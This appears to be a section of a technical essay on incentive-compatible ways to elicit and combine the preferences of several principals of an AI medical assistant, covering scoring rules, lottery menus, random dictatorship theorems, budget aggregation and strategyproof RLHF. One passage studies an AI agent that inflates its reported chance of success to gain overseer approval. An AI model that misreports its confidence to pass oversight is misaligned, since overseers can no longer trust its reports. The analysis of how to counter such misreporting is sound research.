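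The designer could remove the patient's control by scoring each patient's lottery against the choice of another patient, drawn at random from the same group. The lottery would then be a forecast of what other patients want. A patient who knows that their preference is unusual would score higher by hiding it.

Peer prediction is meant to solve this problem by comparing people's reports in more elaborate ways. An early version is Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. The main part of the payment is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's actual share and its typical predicted share. If 40% of patients choose Refer and the typical prediction was 30%, each of them earns log(0.40 / 0.30) = 0.29. If 50% choose Answer and the typical prediction was 60%, each earns −0.18. People who want Refer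 treat their own wish as evidence that others want it too, so they expect Refer to be more common than the group predicts. This gives them a reason to answer honestly even if they expect to be in the minority.

The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they learn from their own answers. Thousands of patients might roughly fit this description, but if a medical assistant has only one regulator, that regulator has no peers to compare itself with.

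Rewarding agreement is simpler, but it often fails. A reviewer who expects colleagues to call nearly every submission acceptable would earn more by calling a weak submission acceptable too. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, show that agreement works better for rankings. Their method gives a person one point for each pair of items they order the same way as a peer and deducts one for each pair they order differently.

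The method assumes that the items have a true order and that everyone sees a noisy version of it. For any pair, people are more likely to see the true order than the reverse, and before looking they have no reason to expect one item to rank above another. If everyone else is honest, honesty gives a person the best chance of receiving at least any given amount. This is stronger than guaranteeing the highest average payment, and it holds even for people who dislike risk. The method allows some people's judgments to be noisier than others', and it also accepts tiers, such as accept, borderline and reject. In tests on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, its payments responded more to the quality of a report than the other tested methods' payments did.

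People can also earn high rewards by all submitting the same fixed ranking, because they then agree on every pair. To keep people from coordinating on features such as presentation order, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the items separately for each person and rephrasing them where possible. They prove that honest rankings then earn the most, tied only with everyone reversing their ranking. But the proof holds only if people have nothing else to coordinate on. Annotators comparing chatbot responses, for example, could still agree to rank longer responses higher.

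The method suits clinicians who are judging which of several answers is medically best, but not principals who want different things. On the original rankings, an honest regulator disagrees with the patients on all three pairs and with the clinicians on two of three, and scores −4. The regulator would score +4 by copying the patients' ranking, so the method rewards it for no longer objecting. The method also ignores the sizes of the probabilities in a lottery, because it scores only their order.

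### When the reporter cares about the result

Even with a suitable event to score against, a scoring rule makes truthful reporting optimal only if the reporter cares about nothing but the payment. An AI's principals also care about what the AI does with their reports.

Suppose the designer has found an event whose probabilities match the patients' true lottery, and pays P times the quadratic score. If the patients add a deviation d(a) to each probability, they lose P · Σ d(a)² on average. Under a linear pool of three principals, the deviation also changes the AI's lottery by d/3. Let V be the amount the patients would pay for one unit of their own utility. They then choose d to maximize

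V · Σ u(a) · d(a) / 3 − P · Σ d(a)²

The deviations must add up to zero, because the reported probabilities must still add up to 1. If ū is the average of the three utilities, the best deviation is

d(a) = ( V / 6P ) · ( u(a) − ū )

For the patients, ū is 0.53. With V = P = 1, the deviations are about 0.08, 0.01 and −0.09, so the patients report (0.68, 0.31, 0.01) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With P = 10, they report (0.61, 0.30, 0.09). Raising the payment shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it. The gain from a small deviation is proportional to its size, while the loss is proportional to the square of its size, so a small enough exaggeration always leaves them better off. With more principals, each has less influence and exaggerates less.

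Exaggeration can help the group. If all three principals have V = P = 1 and exaggerate optimally, the linear pool changes from (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) to (0.33, 0.43, 0.23). Refer, the action with the highest total utility, gains probability because each principal shifts its report in proportion to its own utilities. But V depends on wealth as well as need. A principal who would pay twice as much for the same improvement exaggerates twice as much, so the scheme gives richer principals more influence.

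*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses a similar conflict. A mayor asks a weather forecaster, who is related to the owner of a banquet hall, whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in the hall. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster gains from each decision, she can subtract that gain from the payment, which makes honesty optimal again. For the patients, the designer would subtract V · Σ u(a) · r(a) / 3. The designer could instead subtract the exaggeration from the report, because under the quadratic score the exaggeration doesn't depend on the patients' true lottery. Both corrections require the patients' utilities, which the designer was trying to do without.

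A rough estimate of the utilities still helps. If the designer estimates the utilities and subtracts the gain they imply, the patients exaggerate only in proportion to the errors in the estimate. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind on how much an expert can gain by misreporting, how far the report can be from the truth, and how much the decision-maker can lose.

### Accurate decisions from inaccurate reports

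A designer who mainly needs a good decision may not need honest reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that reports its probability of success and then needs approval to act. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, but the agent also values approval, which depends on the same report. The paper's general formula for small exaggerations divides the reporter's marginal gain by the curvature of the score. For the linear pool and the quadratic score, this gives the same result as the calculation above.

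They also prove that the overseer can't avoid the conflict by choosing a better approval rule. Approval must depend on the report to separate good proposals from bad ones, and that gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. As long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent, the overseer's best rule always creates this problem.

However, the overseer can predict the exaggeration and raise the approval threshold to offset it. Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success. The agent's quadratic score subtracts the squared difference between its report and its belief, and approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale. An agent with a 40% chance would be willing to report up to 70%, since (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, so the overseer approves only reports of 70% or more. An agent with a 50% chance reports 70%, losing 0.04 in accuracy but gaining 0.09 from approval. An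 agent with a 35% chance would lose about 0.12 by reporting 70%, so it reports honestly and isn't approved. The overseer approves exactly the right agents without knowing how common each type is. Instead of using a cutoff, the overseer can also make approval gradually more likely as the report rises, provided the probability increases steeply enough.

The decisions are accurate even though every agent whose chance of success is between 40% and 70% reports 70%. Nobody can recover the true probabilities from such reports. This matters little for a single yes-or-no decision, but a designer who wants to pool lotteries needs those probabilities, so raising the bar for approval doesn't help. The overseer must also know how much the agent values approval and later observe whether the action succeeded, and wishes provide neither piece of information.

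### Paying experts for recommendations

The principals might instead ask an expert which action would serve them best. The expert forecasts the consequences of actions, which are observable. But if the principals follow the advice, they observe the consequences of only the action they take, and the expert can influence which action that is.

Hudson retells an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In medical terms, suppose one treatment works in 50% of cases and another in 25%. The hospital will use whichever treatment the expert rates higher, and will pay the expert by the logarithmic rule for the forecast about that treatment. An honest expert scores log 0.5 = −0.69 on average. An expert who claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, but forecasts the worse one honestly, gets the hospital to choose the worse one and scores −0.56 on average, because its results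 are more predictable. According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm's 2010 impossibility result shows that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such manipulation if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem by paying the expert a fixed share of the utility the principal ends up with, so the expert wants what the principal wants and recommends the best action. The principal can also learn the expected utility of that action by selling shares at gradually rising prices. If each share pays a dollar per unit of utility, an expert who expects 0.7 units will keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the principal can't strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as the probability of a side effect, without distorting the recommendation. An expert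 paid for such details would favour actions with predictable results.

Someone must therefore measure the principal's utility after each outcome. An expert who advises patients, clinicians and a regulator together would need a share of their combined utility, so the designer would again need a common unit for their utilities.

Other schemes don't require measured utilities. Hudson proposes hiring at least two experts and scoring each one's accuracy relative to the others'. Steering the principal towards a predictable action makes forecasting easier for every expert, so none gains an advantage from it. The main theorem assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, models trained on this objective gave more accurate predictions and led to better decisions for the principal.

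Randomizing the decision also works, and suits an AI that follows a soft policy. According to Chen, Kash and Ruberry, strictly rewarding honest forecasts about every action requires giving every action some chance of being chosen. The scoring rule then divides the outcome-dependent part of the payment by the probability of the chosen action, to make up for how rarely the principal observes that action's outcome. For an action with a 1% chance, that part is 100 times as large. Hudson objects that people may not be willing to take bad actions at random, and that learning about very unlikely actions takes a lot of data. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, compensation for the expert's interests, and competition between experts as interchangeable ways of dealing with advice that determines which outcome the principal observes. None of these methods reveals what the principals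 want, so the principals have to state their wishes separately or evaluate the forecasts themselves.

### Choosing from a curved menu

A menu gives the principal a reason to be honest without any payment. In *Responsive Lotteries*, Feige and Tennenholtz (2011) let one person choose a lottery from a designed set, then carry it out. A bad choice lowers the person's chance of getting what they want.

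The shape of the menu affects what the designer can learn from people's choices. All lotteries over three actions form a triangle, and each corner makes one action certain. If the patients could choose any point in the triangle, they would choose the Answer corner, and the designer would learn their favourite action but nothing about how much they like Refer. Any menu with corners has this problem, because people with different utilities can have the same best corner.

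A disc has no corners. The point that gives the patients the highest expected utility is the one farthest in the direction of their utilities, and a different direction leads to a different point. The largest disc that fits in the triangle has its centre at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and a radius of 1/√6, or about 0.41. The patients' best lottery on it is

p(a) = 1/3 + (1/√6) · ( u(a) − ū ) / √( Σ (u(b) − ū)² )

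The square root is 0.71 for the patients, so they choose about (0.60, 0.37, 0.03). To recover their utilities, the designer sets Refuse to 0 and Answer to 1. Refer is then worth (0.37 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or 0.60, which is correct. The patients would choose the same lottery if their utilities were three times as large, so the designer can learn their utilities from the menu only up to scale.

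*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) describes exactly which menus work. A menu's edge must have no straight parts, so that each person has a single best lottery, and no corners, so that each lottery is best for only one utility function up to scale. A rectangle with rounded corners fails because its sides are straight, and the overlap of two discs fails because it has two corners.

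Rewarding truthful reports this way leaves the principal worse off than always getting their favourite action. The patients' lottery on the disc has an expected utility of 0.82, compared with 1 for always getting an answer, and the assistant refuses 3% of the time even though refusal is their worst outcome. A refused patient may regret not having reported different utilities. The loss grows with the number of actions. In the largest ball that fits inside the set of lotteries over n actions, no lottery gives any action a probability above 2/n, so with ten actions a principal's favourite gets at most 20%.

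The incentive to be honest is also weak. If the patients act as if Refer were worth 0.4 to them instead of 0.6, they choose (0.64, 0.30, 0.07) and lose only 0.008 in expected utility, so they may not bother to work out their preferences that precisely. The designer can raise their expected utility to 0.98 by giving them their favourite action 90% of the time and using the disc for the other 10%. Honesty is still optimal, but the penalty for the same mistake falls to 0.0008.

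Feige and Tennenholtz suggest offering menus to a small sample of people. Suppose a company wants to give all its employees a gift certificate for the same store. It could offer a few employees a menu of lotteries over certificates for two stores and two amounts of cash, and give each of them whatever their chosen lottery produces. It would then use their choices to pick the store for everyone else. The sampled employees have no reason to manipulate that decision, provided they don't care what their colleagues get. The designer of a medical assistant could sample patients this way. But the regulator cares about what happens to every patient, so it would have a reason to choose strategically.

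### How lotteries and utilities correspond

Scoring rules and menus have the same mathematical structure. Both give the reporter an average of the form

Σ p(a) · x(a)

where p contains probabilities and x contains payoffs. In a scoring rule, the reporter knows the probabilities and the designer sets the payoffs. In a menu, the principal knows the payoffs, which are its utilities, and the designer sets the available probabilities.

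In both cases, let G be the average payoff from the best available report. Each report's payoff is linear in what the reporter privately knows, and G is the maximum of these linear functions, so G is convex. Frongillo and Kash prove that a scheme of this kind rewards honesty exactly when the payoff from each report is tangent to some convex function at that report. For a menu, the slope of G is the chosen lottery. If Answer becomes slightly more valuable to the patients, the value of the disc to them rises by 0.60 times as much, because they get an answer 60% of the time.

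Softmax fits the same pattern. The slope of the convex function

G(u) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · u(a))

is the softmax lottery. This G is the value of a menu that contains every lottery and pays a subsidy of (1/β) · H(p) for choosing p, where H is the entropy from the first derivation of softmax. With β = 1.8, the patients would gain 0.22 in expected utility by switching from their softmax lottery to a certain answer, but they would give up a subsidy of 0.50. So even a principal with no taste for randomness would choose its softmax lottery from this menu. Apart from its sign and the factor 1/β, the subsidy is the function that produces the logarithmic scoring rule. Mathematicians call G and the negative of the subsidy convex duals, because the slope of one converts utilities into probabilities and the slope of the other converts them back, up to a constant. Unlike the disc, this menu also reveals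 how strong the patients' preferences are, but only relative to the subsidy, so the designer needs a subsidy whose worth to each principal is known.

The revelation principle, a basic result in incentive design, makes the correspondence practical. If a designer knows which lottery a person with given utilities would choose from a menu, they can ask for the person's utilities and choose that lottery for them. The person then does best by answering honestly, because the designer makes the choice the person would have made. The designer can also convert a choice from the disc back into utilities. For a principal who follows expected utility theory, asking for a lottery from a known menu is therefore the same as asking for utilities. A designer who wants to add up several principals' utilities still has to choose a unit for each of them.

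The lottery the patients choose depends on the menu. From a disc with half the radius they would choose (0.47, 0.35, 0.18), and from the full triangle (1, 0, 0). None of these lotteries gives the share of questions they want the assistant to answer. If a designer pooled them as if they were wishes, the result would depend partly on the shape of the menu. But if a principal wants a fair split, as a hospital might between two clinics, converting its choice into utilities would misrepresent what it wants.

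Choosing from a menu might also be easier than reporting a utility function. *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation* points out that schemes based on the revelation principle ask for complete utility functions, which can be too large to communicate or too hard to work out. For the menu, Feige and Tennenholtz imagine a screen with a slider for each option and a pie chart of the resulting chances, but they think this would be practical only for a fairly small number of options, perhaps four.

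## Truthfulness without payments

When several principals' reports jointly decide what an AI does, and the designer can't pay anyone, the designer needs a strategyproof rule, under which no principal can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If there are three or more actions and principals may have any preferences, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimous wishes are random dictatorships. A random dictatorship draws one principal at random, with fixed probabilities, and takes that principal's favourite action. Better rules exist when principals' preferences or circumstances meet special conditions.

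### Gibbard's theorem for rankings

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies rules that turn everyone's rankings into a lottery over the options. One strategyproof rule draws a ballot at random and picks its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter can't gain by lying under the second rule, because a false ranking can only change the result to the option the voter likes less.

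Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules, each of which either uses only one ballot (a unilateral rule) or always picks one of the same two options (a duple rule).

Gibbard considers a voter who swaps two neighbouring options in a ranking. Suppose the patients swap Refer and Refuse, their two lowest options, and this changes the probability of Answer. If the swap makes Answer more likely, patients who care almost only about Answer will submit the false ranking. If it makes Answer less likely, those whose true ranking is the swapped one will submit the unswapped one instead. So under a strategyproof rule, a swap can change only the probabilities of the two swapped options. Gibbard then shows that the size of this change is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the voter's own ranking and produces the unilateral rules, and one that depends only on how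 each voter orders the two swapped options and produces the duple rules.

Most designers would also want the rule to avoid any option that everyone ranks below some other option. This requirement excludes duple rules, since everyone might prefer a third option to the two that a duple rule chooses between. It also requires each unilateral rule to pick its voter's favourite, which leaves only random dictatorship.

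In the medical example, random dictatorship with equal chances answers, refers and refuses a third of the time each. The principals' expected utilities are:

| | Patients | Clinicians | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.400 |
| Always refer | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.600 |

All three principals would be better off if the assistant always referred. Under random dictatorship, it refers a third of the time, and only because Refer is the clinicians' favourite. If the assistant served only the patients and the regulator, it would never refer, although both prefer a certain referral (0.6) to an even chance of their best and worst actions (0.5).

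Gibbard also proved that only a plain dictatorship can guarantee that no other lottery is better for everyone. With the clinicians as dictators, the assistant would choose Refer here, but if they came to prefer Refuse, it would refuse every question, whatever the patients wanted.

*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis from rankings to any finite set of messages voters can send, including choices from a menu of lotteries. Apart from a technical condition, the strategyproof rules are again mixtures of unilateral and duple rules.

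### Hylland's theorem for utilities

Asking for utilities so that the rule can detect a good compromise doesn't help. The economist Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that even if everyone reports a full utility function, the only strategyproof rules that pick an option for certain whenever it is everyone's favourite are random dictatorships. By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers lotteries reported by principals who maximize expected utility.

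Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof, which starts with two principals. Suppose their favourites differ, but one of them likes the other's favourite almost as much as its own. That principal could name the other's favourite and get it for certain. To prevent this misreport, the rule must give nearly all the probability to the two favourites. Further steps show that each principal's share must stay the same whatever the two favourites are. Suppose each share is one half.

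Suppose a strategyproof rule for the patients and the regulator gives Refer a positive probability as a compromise between Answer and Refuse. Under such a rule, an action can't lose probability when a principal reports a higher utility for it, so Refer must also have a positive probability when both principals like it almost as much as their favourites.

In a different case, the patients like Refer best, Answer almost as much and Refuse not at all. If they are honest, the assistant refers half the time and refuses the other half. If they pretend that Answer is their favourite, they get one of the two actions they like whenever the assistant doesn't refuse. To keep them honest, the rule must therefore make the assistant refuse at least half the time in the original case. By a symmetric argument for the regulator, the assistant must also answer at least half the time, which leaves no probability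 for Refer. The proof extends to larger groups by treating two principals as one.

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback with 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks the second choice, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite.

The proof relies on utilities that can be arbitrarily close together. If principals can report utilities only in steps of size η, a strategyproof rule can give some probability to a compromise. For two principals and three actions, Dutta and colleagues construct a rule that sometimes gives the middle action a probability of up to η / (1 + η), which is 20% for steps of 1/4 and 11% for steps of 1/8. They also prove that such rules approach random dictatorship as the steps shrink.

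Giving up unanimity also makes compromise possible. The designer could draw a principal at random and let that principal choose from the disc-shaped menu described earlier. Honesty would still be optimal, and the expected utilities would be 0.60 for the patients, 0.65 for the clinicians and 0.49 for the regulator. But the assistant would sometimes refuse even if all three principals liked refusal least.

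### Ruling out majority cycles

Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers only groups in which one option beats each of the others in a majority vote. If the number of voters is odd and every option can win, the strategyproof rules are mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that picks the majority winner. In the medical example, the majority winner is Refer.

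The restriction must hold for false reports too. The patients can create a cycle by moving Refer to the bottom of their ranking. Refer then beats Answer, Answer beats Refuse, and Refuse beats Refer, each by two votes to one. If the designer handles cycles with a maximal lottery, each action gets a probability of 1/3. With the patients' original utilities, this would lower their expected utility from 0.6 to 0.533. But if Refer were worth only 0.4 to them, it would raise their expected utility from 0.4 to 0.467. Brandt proves that the restriction can't be loosened much, because only random dictatorships remain on larger sets of preferences that are sufficiently connected.

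### Moving phantoms

A different way out is to assume that principals care about the probabilities themselves. Researchers on budget aggregation study groups that must divide a fixed budget, such as a city's spending or the hours of a workshop. Each voter reports an ideal division p and dislikes an outcome a by the sum of absolute differences:

Σ | a(x) − p(x) |

An AI's lottery over actions also divides a fixed total. Under the linear pool, the medical assistant's lottery is (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), at a distance of 0.53 from the patients' ideal of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the patients report (1, 0, 0) instead, the pool becomes (0.47, 0.30, 0.23) and the distance halves to 0.27.

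With only two actions, the designer could use the median. A principal who wants more answers than the median can't raise it by exaggerating, because its report is already above the median. With three actions, the medians may not add up to 1. In the example, they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

Rupert Freeman and co-authors solved this problem in 2021 with moving-phantom mechanisms, which add artificial votes called phantoms. For n principals, the procedure is:

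1. For each action, add n + 1 phantoms to the n real votes. All the phantoms start at 0, so every median is 0.
2. Raise the phantoms along paths fixed in advance, which are the same for every action.
3. For each action, keep taking the median of the real votes and the phantoms.
4. Stop when the medians add up to 1, and use them as the AI's probabilities.

Different paths give different rules. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, describe the independent-markets rule, in which the phantoms rise together but at different speeds. With three principals, they are at 3t, 2t, t and 0 at time t, with a maximum of 1. At t = 1/6, the medians in the example add up to only 0.77. At t = 1/3, the phantoms are at 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the medians add up to 1:

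| Action | Real votes | Real votes and phantoms in order | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, **1/3**, 0.6, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |
| Refer | 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.3, 0.3, **1/3**, 0.6, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |
| Refuse | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, **1/3**, 0.6, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 |

If the patients exaggerate to (1, 0, 0), their vote for Answer rises from 0.6 to 1, but both numbers are above the median. Their votes for Refer and Refuse fall to 0, but they were already below the median. The result is still (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

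Some misreports change the result, but they never help the principal. If a principal lies while the phantoms stay fixed, each median stays the same or moves away from what the principal truly wants. If the medians then add up to more than 1, the phantoms must move down until the total is 1 again, and if they add up to less, the phantoms must move up. This correction might bring some probabilities closer to the principal's ideal, but in total it can't be larger than the movement caused by the lie, so the result is never closer to the ideal overall.

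### Fairness, efficiency and whole numbers

Another moving-phantom mechanism, the utilitarian rule, raises the phantoms one after another and minimizes the sum of everyone's distances, but it can ignore minorities. If two principals want the assistant always to answer and one wants it always to refuse, the assistant always answers under the utilitarian rule. Under the independent-markets rule, it answers two-thirds of the time and refuses one-third. In *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*, Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026) call rules like independent markets single-minded proportional, because when each person wants the whole budget spent on a single option, each option's share of the budget equals the fraction of people who support it.

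Requiring proportionality can lower the principals' total utility. Cembrano and colleagues measure a principal's utility by the overlap between its ideal distribution and the outcome, which is 1 minus half the distance between them. In the worst case, any proportional rule falls short of the highest possible total by a factor of n / (2√n − 1) with n principals, or (√m + 1) / 2 with m actions. Their new rule, UtilProp, never exceeds either bound, so with three actions it falls short by at most a factor of 1.37, however many principals there are. On every set of reports, it also gives at least as much total utility as every previously known truthful and proportional rule.

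Cembrano and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that every truthful and proportional rule sometimes produces an outcome that could be improved for one voter without hurting any other. They also study a stronger form of fairness, in which each of the n voters controls 1/n of the budget and spends it only on options that don't receive more than that voter wants. No truthful rule that treats all options alike can guarantee this form of fairness.

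An AI can sample from any lottery, but some resources come only in whole units. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues show that if voters can report fractions while the outcome must be in whole units, a truthful rule that can produce every outcome must be a dictatorship. Choosing a single action with certainty is equivalent to allocating one unit. If voters must also report whole units, a version of moving phantoms is truthful, but rounding the result of the independent-markets rule with a standard method usually isn't truthful.

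### Distance from an ideal lottery

All these results depend on how principals judge lotteries, and distance from their ideal lottery is a poor measure for someone who cares about what the AI does. Moving 10% of the probability from Answer to Refer takes the lottery as far from the patients' ideal as moving 10% from Answer to Refuse. With the original utilities, the first change lowers their expected utility by 0.04 and the second lowers it by 0.10.

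The two views can even reverse everyone's preferences:

| | Patients | Clinicians | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to the ideal | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Distance from always referring to the ideal | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Expected utility of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Expected utility of always referring | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Judged by distance, all three principals prefer the even split. Judged by expected utility, all three prefer that the assistant always refer.

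Principals who maximize expected utility would also put all the probability on their favourite action instead of reporting a mixture. A proportional rule then gives each action a probability equal to its share of supporters, which is random dictatorship again. Moving phantoms suit principals who want a particular division for its own sake, such as hospitals that want to split referrals between two clinics.

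### Approving and disapproving

Suppose instead that each principal divides the actions into good and bad ones and cares only about the probability of getting a good one. Such a principal can be indifferent between several actions, which the theorem for rankings excludes. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that random dictatorship can't be extended to principals with arbitrary indifferences without losing efficiency or strategyproofness. But if everyone has only two levels of preference, picking the action with the most approvals is both efficient and strategyproof. A principal can't gain by lying, because approving a bad action or withholding approval from a good one can never raise the probability that a good action wins.

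The rule can be unfair, however. If the patients and clinicians approve only Answer and the regulator approves only Refuse, the regulator never gets what it wants. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong asked in 2005 whether any rule could be strategyproof, efficient and fair. Florian Brandl and co-authors proved in 2021 that no rule can be all three, even if fairness means only that each person has some chance of getting an action they approve. Their computer-aided proof covers hundreds of combinations of preferences.

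Designers can have any two of the three properties. One fair and strategyproof rule gives each principal an equal share of the probability and puts that share on whichever of the principal's approved actions has the most approvals overall. This rule can be inefficient. Suppose five principals approve {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C}. Action C has three approvals and the others have two each. If ties split a principal's share equally, the lottery over A, B, C and D is (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2). Changing it to (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3) would give the last principal 0.1 more and leave the other four exactly as well off.

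Approval voting stops being truthful if principals care about differences between the actions they approve. In the medical example, suppose each principal approves every action worth at least 0.6 to it. All three then approve Refer, and the assistant always refers. If the patients withdraw their approval of Refer, Refer and Answer tie at two approvals each. A coin toss between the two is worth 0.8 to the patients, while a certain referral is worth 0.6.

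### Work whose results people keep

People often reveal what they want by doing a task themselves. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people work and then acts to maximize the sum of their payoffs, which it infers from their work. A person might behave unnaturally to influence the robot, but doing so is costly if people keep the results of their own work. Person i therefore chooses work τ to maximize

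β · Rᵢ(τ) + expected Rᵢ(robot's action)

where Rᵢ is the person's payoff and β measures how much their own work matters compared with the robot's action.

Without the first term, manipulation is easy. Some robots learn by matching the average features of everyone's demonstrations, such as how much time people spend in each place. One of N people can move that average towards their own ideal by demonstrating N times the ideal minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations, or as close to that as possible. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best such demonstration quickly.

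If β is large enough, honest work is optimal under any rule. Consider a single choice with payoffs between 0 and M, and let γ be the gap between a person's best and second-best options. A person who chooses any option but the best loses at least β · γ and can gain at most M from the robot's response, so lying is never worthwhile if β is greater than M / γ. In the medical example, M is 1 and γ is 0.4 for every principal, so β must exceed 2.5, which means each principal's own work would have to matter to it more than 2.5 times as much as what the assistant does.

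Lower values of β can also help. Fickinger and colleagues analyse plurality voting among three people and three options, with random tie-breaking and utilities that add up to 1. If the other two people vote for different options, an honest vote for the remaining option creates a three-way tie with an expected utility of 1/3. Voting for a second choice instead makes it win, which is better if the second choice is worth more than 1/3. This is true for a third of possible utility functions. If β is 1, the person must also take the second choice in their own work, and that is worthwhile for only a ninth of utility functions.

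In the medical example, however, this kind of manipulation would help everyone. If all three principals vote honestly, each expects 0.533. If the patients vote for Refer instead, it wins for certain, and each expects more. With β above 1/6, the patients would rather vote honestly, so the assistant wouldn't find the compromise.

A person who works honestly reveals only their favourite option. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a robot that takes turns helping people. It rewards each person for an option only the first time they choose it, so an impatient person goes through the options from best to worst, which gives the robot a ranking. The researchers show that this method loses at most a factor on the order of √(m log m) in total utility when there are m options.

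The approach suits clinicians who answer dose questions themselves before an assistant takes over. It suits a regulator less well, because a regulator doesn't treat patients and faces no direct consequences for a misleading demonstration.

### Strategyproof learning from comparisons

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training on comparisons. It assumes that each labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as length or caution. Labelers compare responses with the usual Bradley–Terry errors, but they may answer as if they had different weights.

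Under an existing method, a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). One labeler cares only about the first feature and has weights (1, 0), while the other cares only about the second and has weights (0, 1). If both are honest, the rewards add up to 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the method picks a. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature and answers with weights (1, −1), the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so the method picks b. The first labeler's true reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In other examples, a single dishonest labeler can reduce the group's total reward to almost nothing.

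Making the method strategyproof doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best achievable total. Their proof uses Gibbard's theorem and a case like the one with 1,000 people. Each labeler has a different favourite, but everyone likes the same second choice almost as much and values everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice is worth nearly k in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. A mixture of dictatorships and duple rules can't reliably find the second choice when it could be any of many responses.

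To do better, they restrict the problem. They assume that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately, by finding the weights that make their comparisons most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region that probably contains the labeler's reported weights.
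3. For every way of choosing one point from each region, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward over all these medians is highest.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would raise every feature with a positive median weight and lower every feature with a negative one. Each labeler would in effect cast one vote per feature, and exaggerating wouldn't change the vote. With limited data, errors in the estimates can flip a median's sign, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, a labeler can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying, times a factor that measures how well the labeler's data cover the possible policies.

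If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

apart from logarithmic terms and another factor for coverage. The first term shrinks as more labelers take part. The second grows with the number of labelers, so doubling them requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant.

The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight in large groups. This happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant case. Mentioning the grant helps students on average, but the median effect is a small loss no matter how many students take part, so the algorithm would leave the grant out.

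The assumption about independent features also excludes the medical example. The probabilities of Answer, Refer and Refuse must add up to 1, so the assistant can't answer more often without referring or refusing less often.

### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features. They consider an AI that chooses between two responses to each question and summarize its behaviour in an impact vector:

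ψ = average over questions of [ (probability of the first response − 1/2) × (features of the first response − features of the second) ]

The vector measures how much of each feature the AI delivers compared with tossing a coin for every question. The designer calculates a person's gain from the AI by multiplying each entry by that person's weight on the feature and adding up the results.

Because the gains are linear in the impact vector, the designer can let people vote on each question separately. If more votes for a response never make it less likely, the rule is strategyproof. A person's vote on one question doesn't affect any other question, and a false vote can't make their preferred response more likely. This is consistent with Hylland's theorem because the theorem applies only when people could have any preferences over the outcomes. The designer can therefore use a majority vote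 on each question, or choose each response with probability equal to its share of the votes.

Using vote shares is equivalent to random dictatorship, which a developer can implement without a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that samples its responses can match each person's expected gain from random dictatorship, exactly in most cases and otherwise as closely as the developer likes.

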